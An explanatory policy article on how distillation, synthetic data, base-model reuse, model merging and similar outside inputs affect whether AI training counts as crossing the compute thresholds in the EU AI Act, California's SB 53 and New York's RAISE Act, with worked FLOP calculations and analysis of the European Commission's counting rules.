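# How outside models and data can keep AI training below compute thresholds, and which counting rules close the gap

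## What compute thresholds measure and where the count stops

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has covered and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed.

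A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. The European Union, California and New York have all enacted one. Crossing the threshold triggers duties, such as testing the model or publishing a safety plan. None of these laws contains a cap, which would forbid training beyond a set amount of compute.

A compute threshold needs a rule for where the count starts and stops. Many developers build on existing models. They may start from weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) that another company produced, train their model to imitate another model's outputs, or buy training data that a model generated. Producing these inputs took compute, and whether it counts toward the new model's total depends on how lawmakers defined the count.

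### Why lawmakers count operations

More compute tends to produce a more capable model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs go with fewer errors in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Compute is less closely related to practical abilities. It predicts average scores over many tasks fairly well but predicts scores on a single task badly. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

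The second advantage of compute thresholds is that they can be applied before a model is trained. Tests of ability need a finished model, whereas a developer has to plan and pay for its chips in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that a model will cross a threshold. Outsiders can also partly check the figure, since a cloud company that rents out the chips can estimate the size of a job without seeing the model. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

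The law-journal article recommends treating a compute threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer study. The compute count doesn't measure danger, but a rough proxy is enough for this purpose.

### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the model's design. For each token of training data, a model makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter (a parameter is one of the learned numbers). The training program then works out how to correct every parameter, which costs about four more. Hence the usual formula:

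training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those count as active. A model that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time has a tenth of the total of a same-sized model that uses them all, if both train on the same number of tokens.

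The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the job achieves. In another of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish, and Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. An outsider who has to guess utilisation can therefore be wrong by a factor of three.

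The two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across the 23 estimates where Erben and colleagues could compare them. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. Errors of that size hardly matter for a model far from the threshold, but one method could give a total of 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.1 × 10^25, with the EU's main threshold between them.

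The formula covers only the training that somebody enters into it. Chip records cover all the computation on the developer's machines, whether or not it was useful, but omit any done on other people's machines.

### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces those that score well. Developers refer to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together as "post-training".

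For years, regulators could almost ignore the compute used after pre-training. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to the research group Epoch AI. Erben and colleagues calculate that one round of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3 405B, a large model from 2024, used about 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to pre-train it. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Epoch AI found that compute for training models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

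Each of these later operations also adds more ability than a pre-training operation does. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark test, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was GPT-4o plus reasoning training that used less than a tenth as much compute as the original pre-training, though o1 also used more compute to produce each answer. A plain sum gives pre-training and later operations the same weight.

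### The thresholds and their status

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What crossing it brings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission guidelines | 10^23 | Commission will usually treat the model as "general-purpose": documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | In use, not legally binding |
| EU, AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk": evaluations, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
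| US, Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and safety duties | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Transparency and safety duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The lower EU figure is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. It applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text, and the Commission allows exceptions above and below it. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP. The higher figure, which is in the Act itself, creates a presumption that a provider can contest, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it.

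The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25, although the Commission must amend it under the same article when technology requires. Erben and colleagues had advised raising it to 10^26 because the lower threshold would capture too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, despite requests from experts and EU governments. The regulation that amended the Act in July delayed rules for high-risk systems but did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose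 models since 2 August, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold anywhere to take effect, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025, and California and New York adopted the same figure. New York's legislature at first paired it with a second test, a compute cost above $100 million, but the final version used California's definition instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York also copied California's revenue test, which reserves the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The governor signed the final text on 27 March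 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Both state laws face some political risk. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a light national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) discusses the order alongside New York's statute.

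South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, also ties safety duties to cumulative training compute and leaves the exact threshold to a presidential decree.

### Four respects in which a rule draws the line

The figures in the table are comparable only if the compute behind them is counted in comparable ways. Each rule has a counted boundary, which separates compute that adds to a model's total from compute that does not. Someone has to draw that boundary in four respects.

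Definitions of training compute differ in which operations they count. The law-journal article uses the term for the final pre-training run alone. Executive Order 14110, by Epoch AI's account, covered pre-training and post-training. The EU's AI Act also includes the generation of synthetic data, meaning training data that a model wrote or labelled. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 for post-training and 2 × 10^24 for generating data. The total is 8 × 10^24 under the first definition, 9.5 × 10^24 under the second and 11.5 × 10^24 under the third, and only the third total exceeds 10^25.

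The total can change far more depending on whose compute is included. Suppose a company downloads a model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, then trains it further with 10^23 FLOP. If only the company's own training counts, the total is 10^23 FLOP. If the original training counts too, the total is about two hundred times as high. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, addressed this question. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning itself used more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

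A compute count also depends on which stages of a model's development and use it includes. Developers carry out many experiments before the final training run or runs, which set the weights of the released model. Erben and colleagues would exclude these experiments, arguing that they add more to general knowledge than to any one model. The EU's count includes compute used to improve a model before deployment. It excludes the compute a model later uses to answer users, though for a popular system this can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude, and some models answer better when they use more of it.

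The last respect is where the operations took place. No threshold in the table exempts compute because of the country it ran in, so the limit here is mostly practical. A developer can log the operations on its own chips but not those on the chips behind another company's API, the interface through which customers send requests to a model on its owner's machines. Erben and colleagues point out that this restricts what a rule can feasibly include, whatever its wording.

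Outside inputs are weights, model outputs and data made with compute that falls outside the count, and upstream compute is the compute used to make them.

### False reports, structuring and efficiency

Under a hypothetical rule that sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP and counts only a developer's own operations, three developers each report 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The first used 1.5 × 10^25 but left a run out of its report. The second planned to generate its own training data, but bought the data from another firm because generating it would have put the developer over the threshold. The third found a better training method that needed fewer operations.

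Only the first has broken the rule. Catching it requires verification, and Erben and colleagues distinguish between a developer that understates a run it declares and one that doesn't declare the run at all. They suggest comparing the two estimation methods and protecting whistleblowers. Europe's capacity for such checks is in doubt. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter whose signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use.

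An audit of the second developer would find nothing wrong, because the developer's report is true. This is structuring, which means lawfully arranging the work so that the total stays below the threshold. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of the count creates an incentive for designs that technically comply but defeat the threshold's purpose. Better auditing would not fix this, so a regulator would have to change which compute counts or add a second test.

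The third case is ordinary progress. According to one estimate in the law-journal article, better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. Over three years that is a factor of 16, so a result that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24. It isn't obvious how a regulator should respond. Keeping the threshold at a constant level of ability would mean lowering it over time, but a regulator with few staff, or a society that has learned to cope with models of that level, has reasons to raise it.

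Developers can use the same technique for efficiency or for structuring. Epoch AI notes that companies practise distillation, the training of a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", because small models are faster and cheaper to run. A company that distils to stay below a threshold does the same thing for a different reason. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. That search could turn up all three of the imaginary developers.

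## How outside inputs lower the counted total

A rule that counts only the final training run leaves out the compute used to produce outside inputs. The amount left out depends on the kind of input.

Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it (two operations per active parameter instead of six), but the model a developer runs to help with training is often much larger than the one being trained.

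Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four techniques that can keep a capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, enlarging small models, and spending more compute on each answer after training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime attaches duties to the compute used in the fourth technique. That compute is not an outside input, because it is spent after training and leaves the weights unchanged.

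### Further training of a base model

Training normally starts from random weights, but a developer can start instead from a model that is already trained, called a base model. The new run loads the base model's weights from a file, which adds no training operations.

Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. If the base model's compute counted toward each version, every version of the largest Llama model, however small the change, would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

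Pistillo and Villalobos worry about further training on a much larger scale. In their example, a developer has a model below the threshold and wants a better one. Training the better model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer continues training the old model on general data. If the original run took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the continuation takes 7 × 10^24, the model has had 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training, though neither run reached 10^25. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have left a gap of this kind. As Pistillo and Villalobos read it, further training would have counted only if the starting model already exceeded 10^26.

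Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to produce existing weights counts toward the new model's cumulative total. A separate test determines whether the company that does the further training also takes on a provider's duties. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a base model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

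### Distillation from soft labels

In ordinary pre-training, the text supplies the right answer. After "The capital of France is", the next token is "Paris", and the model learns to make that token more likely. In distillation, a teacher model processes the same text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might give "Paris" 90%, "a" 4% and thousands of other tokens much less. These probabilities are called soft labels. The student model learns to reproduce all of them, and together they carry more information than the one correct token.

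Soft labels hardly change the cost of the student's run, since the student still makes one prediction per token and the program still corrects the same parameters. The extra compute is all on the teacher's side. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) combines the costs in one formula. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter (the paper uses a more exact figure because it studies small models), it becomes:

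total = 6 × N_S × D_S + a × 2 × N_T × D_S + b × 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the active parameters of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The values of a and b range from 0 to 1. Setting a to 1 counts the compute the teacher uses to produce the soft labels, and setting b to 1 counts the compute used to train the teacher.

The paper uses the switches for budgeting. A company that already runs the teacher as a product can set b to zero, because it would have paid for the training anyway. A company that has stored the soft labels for reuse can set a to zero. Lawmakers have to choose values for the same two switches when they decide which compute counts toward a threshold.

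That difference in purpose matters when one teacher has several students. If each of ten students is assigned the teacher's full training compute, the sum of their totals includes it ten times. This repetition would be a mistake in a measure of electricity use, but it is defensible in a proxy for capability because each student benefited from all of the teacher's training.

The paper also reports that a distilled student always performs worse than a conventionally trained model of the same size when both use the same total compute, including the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation saves compute only when the teacher already exists or has other uses. A distilled model's final-run total is therefore low partly because it leaves out the teacher's training.

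Pistillo and Villalobos describe two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained models demonstrate a task to a new model, which may then surpass them. Reincarnation uses previously trained models to speed up the training of a new one. In both, the earlier models' training is an outside input, just as a teacher model's training is.

### One student, one teacher and three totals

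For example, a student model with 100 billion active parameters might train on 12 trillion tokens. Its teacher has 400 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher produces soft labels for all of the student's tokens.

- Student's training: 6 × 10^11 × (1.2 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP
- Soft labels: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP
- Teacher's training: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

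| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 7.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Student's training and soft labels | 1.68 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Student's training, soft labels and teacher's training | 6.48 × 10^25 | Yes |

All three rows describe the same student, with the same weights and abilities. The largest total is nine times the smallest, and the definition alone determines whether the model crosses the EU's threshold.

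Generating the soft labels takes more compute than the student's entire training whenever the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student. The ratio of the two amounts of compute is N_T ÷ (3 × N_S), which doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

Epoch AI writes that current policies typically count only the student's training run, which would give the lowest total. The EU's total is probably the middle one. The European Commission's guidelines exclude the training of a distillation teacher but otherwise tell providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That probably includes the compute used to generate soft labels, though the guidelines don't list it separately. A developer should at least be able to measure that compute. Erben and colleagues point out that distillation typically requires direct access to a model's internal outputs,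 which suggests that the developer will often run the teacher on its own chips.

### Synthetic text

A teacher model can also generate text, which the student trains on like any other text. Erben and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute: training the teacher, generating the text, and training the student on it. Human-written text requires only the third, and a final-run count includes only the third even when a model wrote the text.

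Running the model that generates synthetic data can take substantial compute. For phi-4, which relied heavily on synthetic data, Epoch AI estimates this at about 25% of the pre-training compute.

The compute used to generate synthetic data is also hard to define, because developers discard much of what their models write. One developer might keep the best of ten answers to a question, and another the best of a hundred. The second uses ten times as much compute per answer kept, though the two finished datasets may look alike.

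In a variant of the worked example, the teacher supplies text instead of soft labels. It generates 12 trillion tokens, of which the developer keeps 3 trillion and combines them with 9 trillion from other sources. The student still trains on 12 trillion tokens, so its training still takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the teacher's text takes 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the tokens the developer keeps and 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP for all 12 trillion. The total, including the student's training, is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP (just below 10^25) if a rule counts only the kept text, and 1.68 × 10^25 FLOP if it counts all the generated text.

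The two rules can give different results even if the developer discards far fewer than 9 trillion tokens. After the student's own training, 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP remain before the total reaches 10^25, which is enough for the teacher to generate 3.5 trillion tokens. If the developer discards more than half a trillion tokens to obtain its 3 trillion, it is above the threshold under the rule that counts discarded tokens and below it under the rule that doesn't.

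The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. In their example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. But the guidelines exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. If somebody had published the 3 trillion tokens before the developer used them, the student's total would be 7.2 × 10^24, even though the student would be the same.

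Text can also be reused after a training run, so one dataset can help train many models, and one model can learn from text from many others. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset of graded answers made with 17 models, many of them closed models with undisclosed compute. A developer that trains on such a dataset can count its own operations exactly and still not know how much compute went into the data.

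### The unreleased teacher

The teacher in the worked example took 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, far above the EU's threshold. If its owner offers it to customers, the owner has duties for the teacher regardless of what happens with the student. Pistillo and Villalobos consider a developer that trains such a teacher, which they call the "Incognito" model, but never puts it on the market. It then distils the teacher into a smaller model whose own training is below the threshold, and sells only the smaller model.

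A developer can lawfully avoid the duties by using an unreleased teacher to train a student only if the duties apply solely to models that reach the market and the student's count leaves out enough of the teacher's compute to stay below the threshold. If the law also covered unreleased models, the developer would have to hide the teacher from the regulator, which would be false reporting rather than structuring.

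Counting the soft labels would not always put the student above the threshold. It does in the worked example, where the total comes to 1.68 × 10^25 FLOP. With half as many training tokens, the student's training would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the labels 4.8 × 10^24. The total of 8.4 × 10^24 would be below the threshold, even though the teacher would be the same unreleased model, which is above it.

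Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the route depends heavily on how thoroughly authorities verify compute reports and whether they look for models that a company uses only internally. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' self-reported figures. None has an independent technical way to confirm that developers have disclosed all relevant training runs, or to detect distillation used to get around a threshold.

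In a milder version of the case, the teacher is also below the threshold. A teacher trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a student trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP would each stay under 10^25 FLOP, and the developer could release both.

### Merged models and assembled experts

A developer can make a new model by combining the weights of finished ones, so there may be no final training run to count. The simplest form of model merging averages each weight across several models with the same architecture. For four models with 100 billion parameters each, this takes about 4 × 10^11 operations, fewer than are needed to train the student in the worked example on a single token.

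Averaging works only if the models are similar, so they usually share a base model. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) averaged specialist models, each of which had extensive further training on a different subject. The merged model scored 6.5 across their benchmarks, while the model the specialists started from scored 31.3. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports milder failures. Merging specialists traded performance in one domain for another, and merging a model that answers briefly with one that reasons at length produced a model that behaved like only one of the two. Both problems were less severe when each model had trained on a mixture of goals before merging.

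The count is ambiguous when merged models share a base model. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and four specialists were each trained from it with another 1.5 × 10^24 and then merged. The merger adds almost no compute. Counting the full history of only one specialist gives 7.5 × 10^24. Counting the base once and adding all the specialist training gives 1.2 × 10^25. Adding up the full history of every specialist gives 3 × 10^25, because the base is counted four times. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the base once. The European Commission tells providers to include the compute behind all the combined weights but has no separate rule for a shared base.

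Developers can also combine separately trained parts into a mixture of experts, in which a small component called a router selects the experts that process each token. Morrison and colleagues started with a trained model of 7 billion parameters and set out to improve its mathematics, coding, use of software tools and safety. For each subject, they built a model with one expert that was a frozen copy of the relevant part of the original and another that they trained on the subject. The four training runs could happen at the same time or months apart, and on different hardware. The researchers then put the four new experts and the original into a single model, averaged the shared layers that had diverged, and trained only the router, using 5% of the fine-tuning data. The combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 scored by a model they retrained on all the subjects together.

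Training the router takes little compute mainly because it uses so little data. Each token still has to pass through the network, and by Erben and colleagues' figures, a frozen parameter takes four operations per token, compared with six for a trained one.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) removes even this step. Each data owner trains an expert alongside a frozen copy of the same public model, which keeps the experts compatible. The owners also train the routing at this stage, so they can combine their experts without any joint training.

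A regulator that counts only the last run would count the router's training in the first project and nothing in the second. If "final training run" means every run that set the released weights, the experts' training counts as well, but several companies may each hold part of the records.

Even with complete records, the total depends on how the rule combines the recorded amounts of compute. Erben and colleagues consider ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, combined into a mixture of experts. They would count only the compute of the largest model, not the sum of 10^26 FLOP, reasoning that the combination mostly pools abilities the models already had. They concede that a developer could hide compute under this rule by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

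### Enlarging a smaller model

A developer can also build a larger model around a small trained one by copying the small model's weights into part of the larger network and filling the rest with new parameters, either derived from the old ones or set separately. Because part of the network is already trained, the larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos put the savings at 20% to 76% of training compute, depending on the method.

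This technique can require very little compute outside the final run. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, the small model accounted for 1% of the total, and the enlarged model matched a conventional one with about half the compute. At those proportions, a model that would normally need 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would need 8 × 10^24, including 8 × 10^22 to train the small model. The total is below 10^25 whether or not the rule counts the small model. Almost all of the reduction happens inside the final run, and in this respect enlargement is more like a better training method than like distillation.

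The counting rule can change the result if the starting model was already large. If training it took 7 × 10^24 FLOP and the enlarged model trains for another 6 × 10^24, the total is 1.3 × 10^25. A cumulative count would put the enlarged model above the threshold, but a final-run count would not.

### Reward models and training environments

A reward model is trained to score another model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. A training environment is a set of tasks with their tools and grading rules, and developers now also use models to write environments. For example, Kimi K2's developers had models generate the tools, tasks and grading rubrics, according to Epoch AI.

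Suppose the reward model is the same size as the model in training. Each token of an attempt takes two operations per parameter to write, two to score, and six to train on. A rule that counts only updates to the weights includes six of these ten operations per parameter. It also omits the reward model's training and any compute used to create the tasks.

The omitted share can be far larger. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searched through possible continuations before each move and then trained on the resulting games. According to Erben and colleagues, the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move and the training about 10^11, so training made up roughly 0.2% of the total. But the developer could not easily have bought these games from someone else, because their value depended on how well the program played at that point in its training.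 Prompts, graded answers and environments are easier to trade because they are useful to many models.

The research institute AllenAI, for example, used outside models to train Tülu 405B. It collected answers to a set of prompts from a pool of outside models and from its own model, had another capable model grade them, and trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model.

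Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone could work out how much of the outside models' training compute belongs in Tülu's total, even with full access to the records, because there is no reliable way to convert a grader's training compute into an improvement in the model it grades. Counting all of it would be absurd, since a grader that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train would push every model it helped train above the EU's threshold, even if it had scored only a handful of answers. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, but its list of exclusions doesn't include the compute used to run them, so scoring presumably counts.

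## The view that all compute that improves a model should count

One way to account for outside models and data is to count every operation that helped improve a model, whether or not it changed the model's weights and no matter whose chips it ran on. The EU's AI Act is the main law built on this idea.

Article 51(2) of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. "Cumulative" means that several runs add up, but the article doesn't specify which activities belong to training. The European Commission relies on Recital 111 for that. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law that help courts interpret it but create no duties themselves. Recital 111 covers compute from all activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities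 of the model prior to deployment", and its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

The second example matters most for outside inputs. Using one model to write training data for another doesn't itself change the second model's weights, but legislators included this compute, so the test is what the compute was used for.

### The case for a broad count

The EU's threshold is meant to find models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and developers can reach that level in different ways. Suppose one developer uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a long pre-training run, while another uses 7 × 10^24 for training and 5 × 10^24 to generate better data. Both use the same amount of compute for the same purpose, so a broad count treats them alike. A rule that counts only training would cover the first developer and exempt the second, giving the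 first a reason to copy the second.

It also treats a developer that buys an input the same as one that makes it. The developer in the earlier structuring example, which bought its data to stay below the threshold, would gain nothing from the purchase.

A test based on purpose should also go out of date more slowly than a list of techniques. Since legislators drafted the Act, developers have moved much of their effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and Recital 111 covers both as written.

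Such a broad count will include some models that aren't dangerous, but the Act allows their providers to contest the presumption. The European Commission advises providers to submit benchmark results, forecasts and details of the model's design, and compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time. The provider bears the burden of proof, cannot rely on its safety measures, and has to carry out its duties while the Commission decides. But a model that a narrow count wrongly leaves out gets no such review unless the Commission chooses to designate it.

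### What the Commission includes and leaves out

Recital 111 gives only three examples, so the European Commission used an annex to its July 2025 guidelines to explain which compute to count. As a general rule, providers should include all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The annex then lists particular cases.

| Compute | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
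| Anything that directly updates the model's weights | Yes |
| Training of existing weights that the model starts from or merges | Yes |
| Generating non-public synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No |
| Training a distillation teacher | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work | No |
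| Research that helps only through what people learn from it | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The last exclusion matters to developers that estimate compute from chip records. Chips often repeat a calculation because storing the result would take too much memory. The records include the repeated work, so a developer can subtract it.

The rule for failed work is harder to apply. Compute spent on rejected samples counts, but compute spent on failed experiments in generating synthetic data doesn't if the developer discards the results, and the guidelines don't explain how to tell the two apart. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter teacher from the earlier example writes four batches of 3 trillion tokens, each from different instructions, and the developer trains the student only on the last batch. If the first three batches were failed experiments, generation adds 2.4 × 10^24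 FLOP. If the developer was choosing the best of four, it adds 9.6 × 10^24. With the student's own 7.2 × 10^24, the total is 9.6 × 10^24 in the first case, which is below the threshold, and 1.68 × 10^25 in the second, which is above it.

Leaving out the compute used to train teacher models is the largest departure from the principle that all compute that improves a model should count. A teacher's training contributes to what its student can do. The guidelines give no reason for the exclusion, though it spares providers from finding out how much compute went into another company's model. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act, as of April 2026, repeats the exclusion for models that write synthetic data.

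As a result, the EU's total reflects the teacher's size but not how long it trained. Soft labels from a teacher with 400 billion active parameters add the same compute to the student's total whether the teacher trained on 2 trillion tokens or 20 trillion, although the longer training takes ten times as much compute and would probably produce a much better teacher. In the earlier example, the student's total is 1.68 × 10^25 FLOP in both cases, so the student's provider has systemic-risk duties unless it successfully contests the presumption.

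The guidelines don't use the broad, cumulative count throughout either. They use it for models with systemic risk and to decide whether a model belongs in that group. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. Synthetic data generation therefore counts toward the 10^25 threshold but not toward the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. In later answers, the Commission blurs this distinction by describing both thresholds in terms of cumulative compute.

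### Who is responsible for the total

The Act places duties on a model's "provider", and a company cannot avoid this role by hiring someone else to do the training. If company A hires company B to develop a model and puts it on the market under A's name, A is the provider. If a consortium builds a model, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. Less clear arrangements need a case-by-case judgement about who had authority over the training, and the Commission would take contracts into account.

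A provider's later work on a model also adds to the total. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the provider, or someone acting for it, does to the model afterwards. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law-firm comparison of the draft and final texts, stresses that such work never creates a new model. Although Recital 111 refers to compute used before deployment, the Commission expects providers to keep monitoring compute after release. If a company releases a model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains it twice more with 3 × 10^23 FLOP each time, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company has two weeks to notify the Commission.

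As a side effect, this broad idea of a model can give new releases more time to comply. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission accepts that a new release may still qualify for the later date if it descends from an older pre-training run by the same provider, even if it is sold under a new name.

The guidelines may also cover some of the unreleased teachers that worried Pistillo and Villalobos. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. One could argue that training the student is such a process. The guidelines don't mention this case, and a developer could reply that its product no longer needs the teacher once the student is trained.

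### The one-third rule

Different rules apply when an independent company modifies somebody else's model. The Act says that modification can produce a new model but doesn't say when the downstream modifier becomes its provider. The European Commission borrows a principle from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. It therefore treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

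The indicative test for such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. For example, training on 100 billion extra tokens takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many active parameters.

A modifier that passes the limit has to document only its own changes and training data if the original model posed no systemic risk. If the original did pose systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

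If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission replaces the unknown figure with a legal threshold. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for an original with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

A modifier is usually at a disadvantage if it doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP before it becomes a provider, about 90 times as much as one that doesn't. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask for the figure, or to work it out from the number of parameters and training tokens if the original developer has published them.

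The rule has another weakness when the original model has no systemic risk. In that case, the guidelines define training compute as the compute used to update weights, so the comparison appears to leave out the compute a modifier uses to generate synthetic data. A modifier could use 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP for training and another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate the data, and still be below a limit of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

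### A model above the threshold without a responsible provider

Suppose company A releases a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Company B, which is unrelated to A, trains it further with 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and sells the result. B has used about 32% of the original compute, just under a third. The modified model's total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, because the annex counts the training of the weights B started from.

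Company A has no systemic-risk duties, since its own model is below 10^25 FLOP and Company B wasn't acting on its behalf. Company B doesn't meet the indicative test for becoming a provider, so under a plain reading of the guidelines it has no duties either. The resulting model is above the EU's threshold, but nobody has to assess its risks or notify the Commission.

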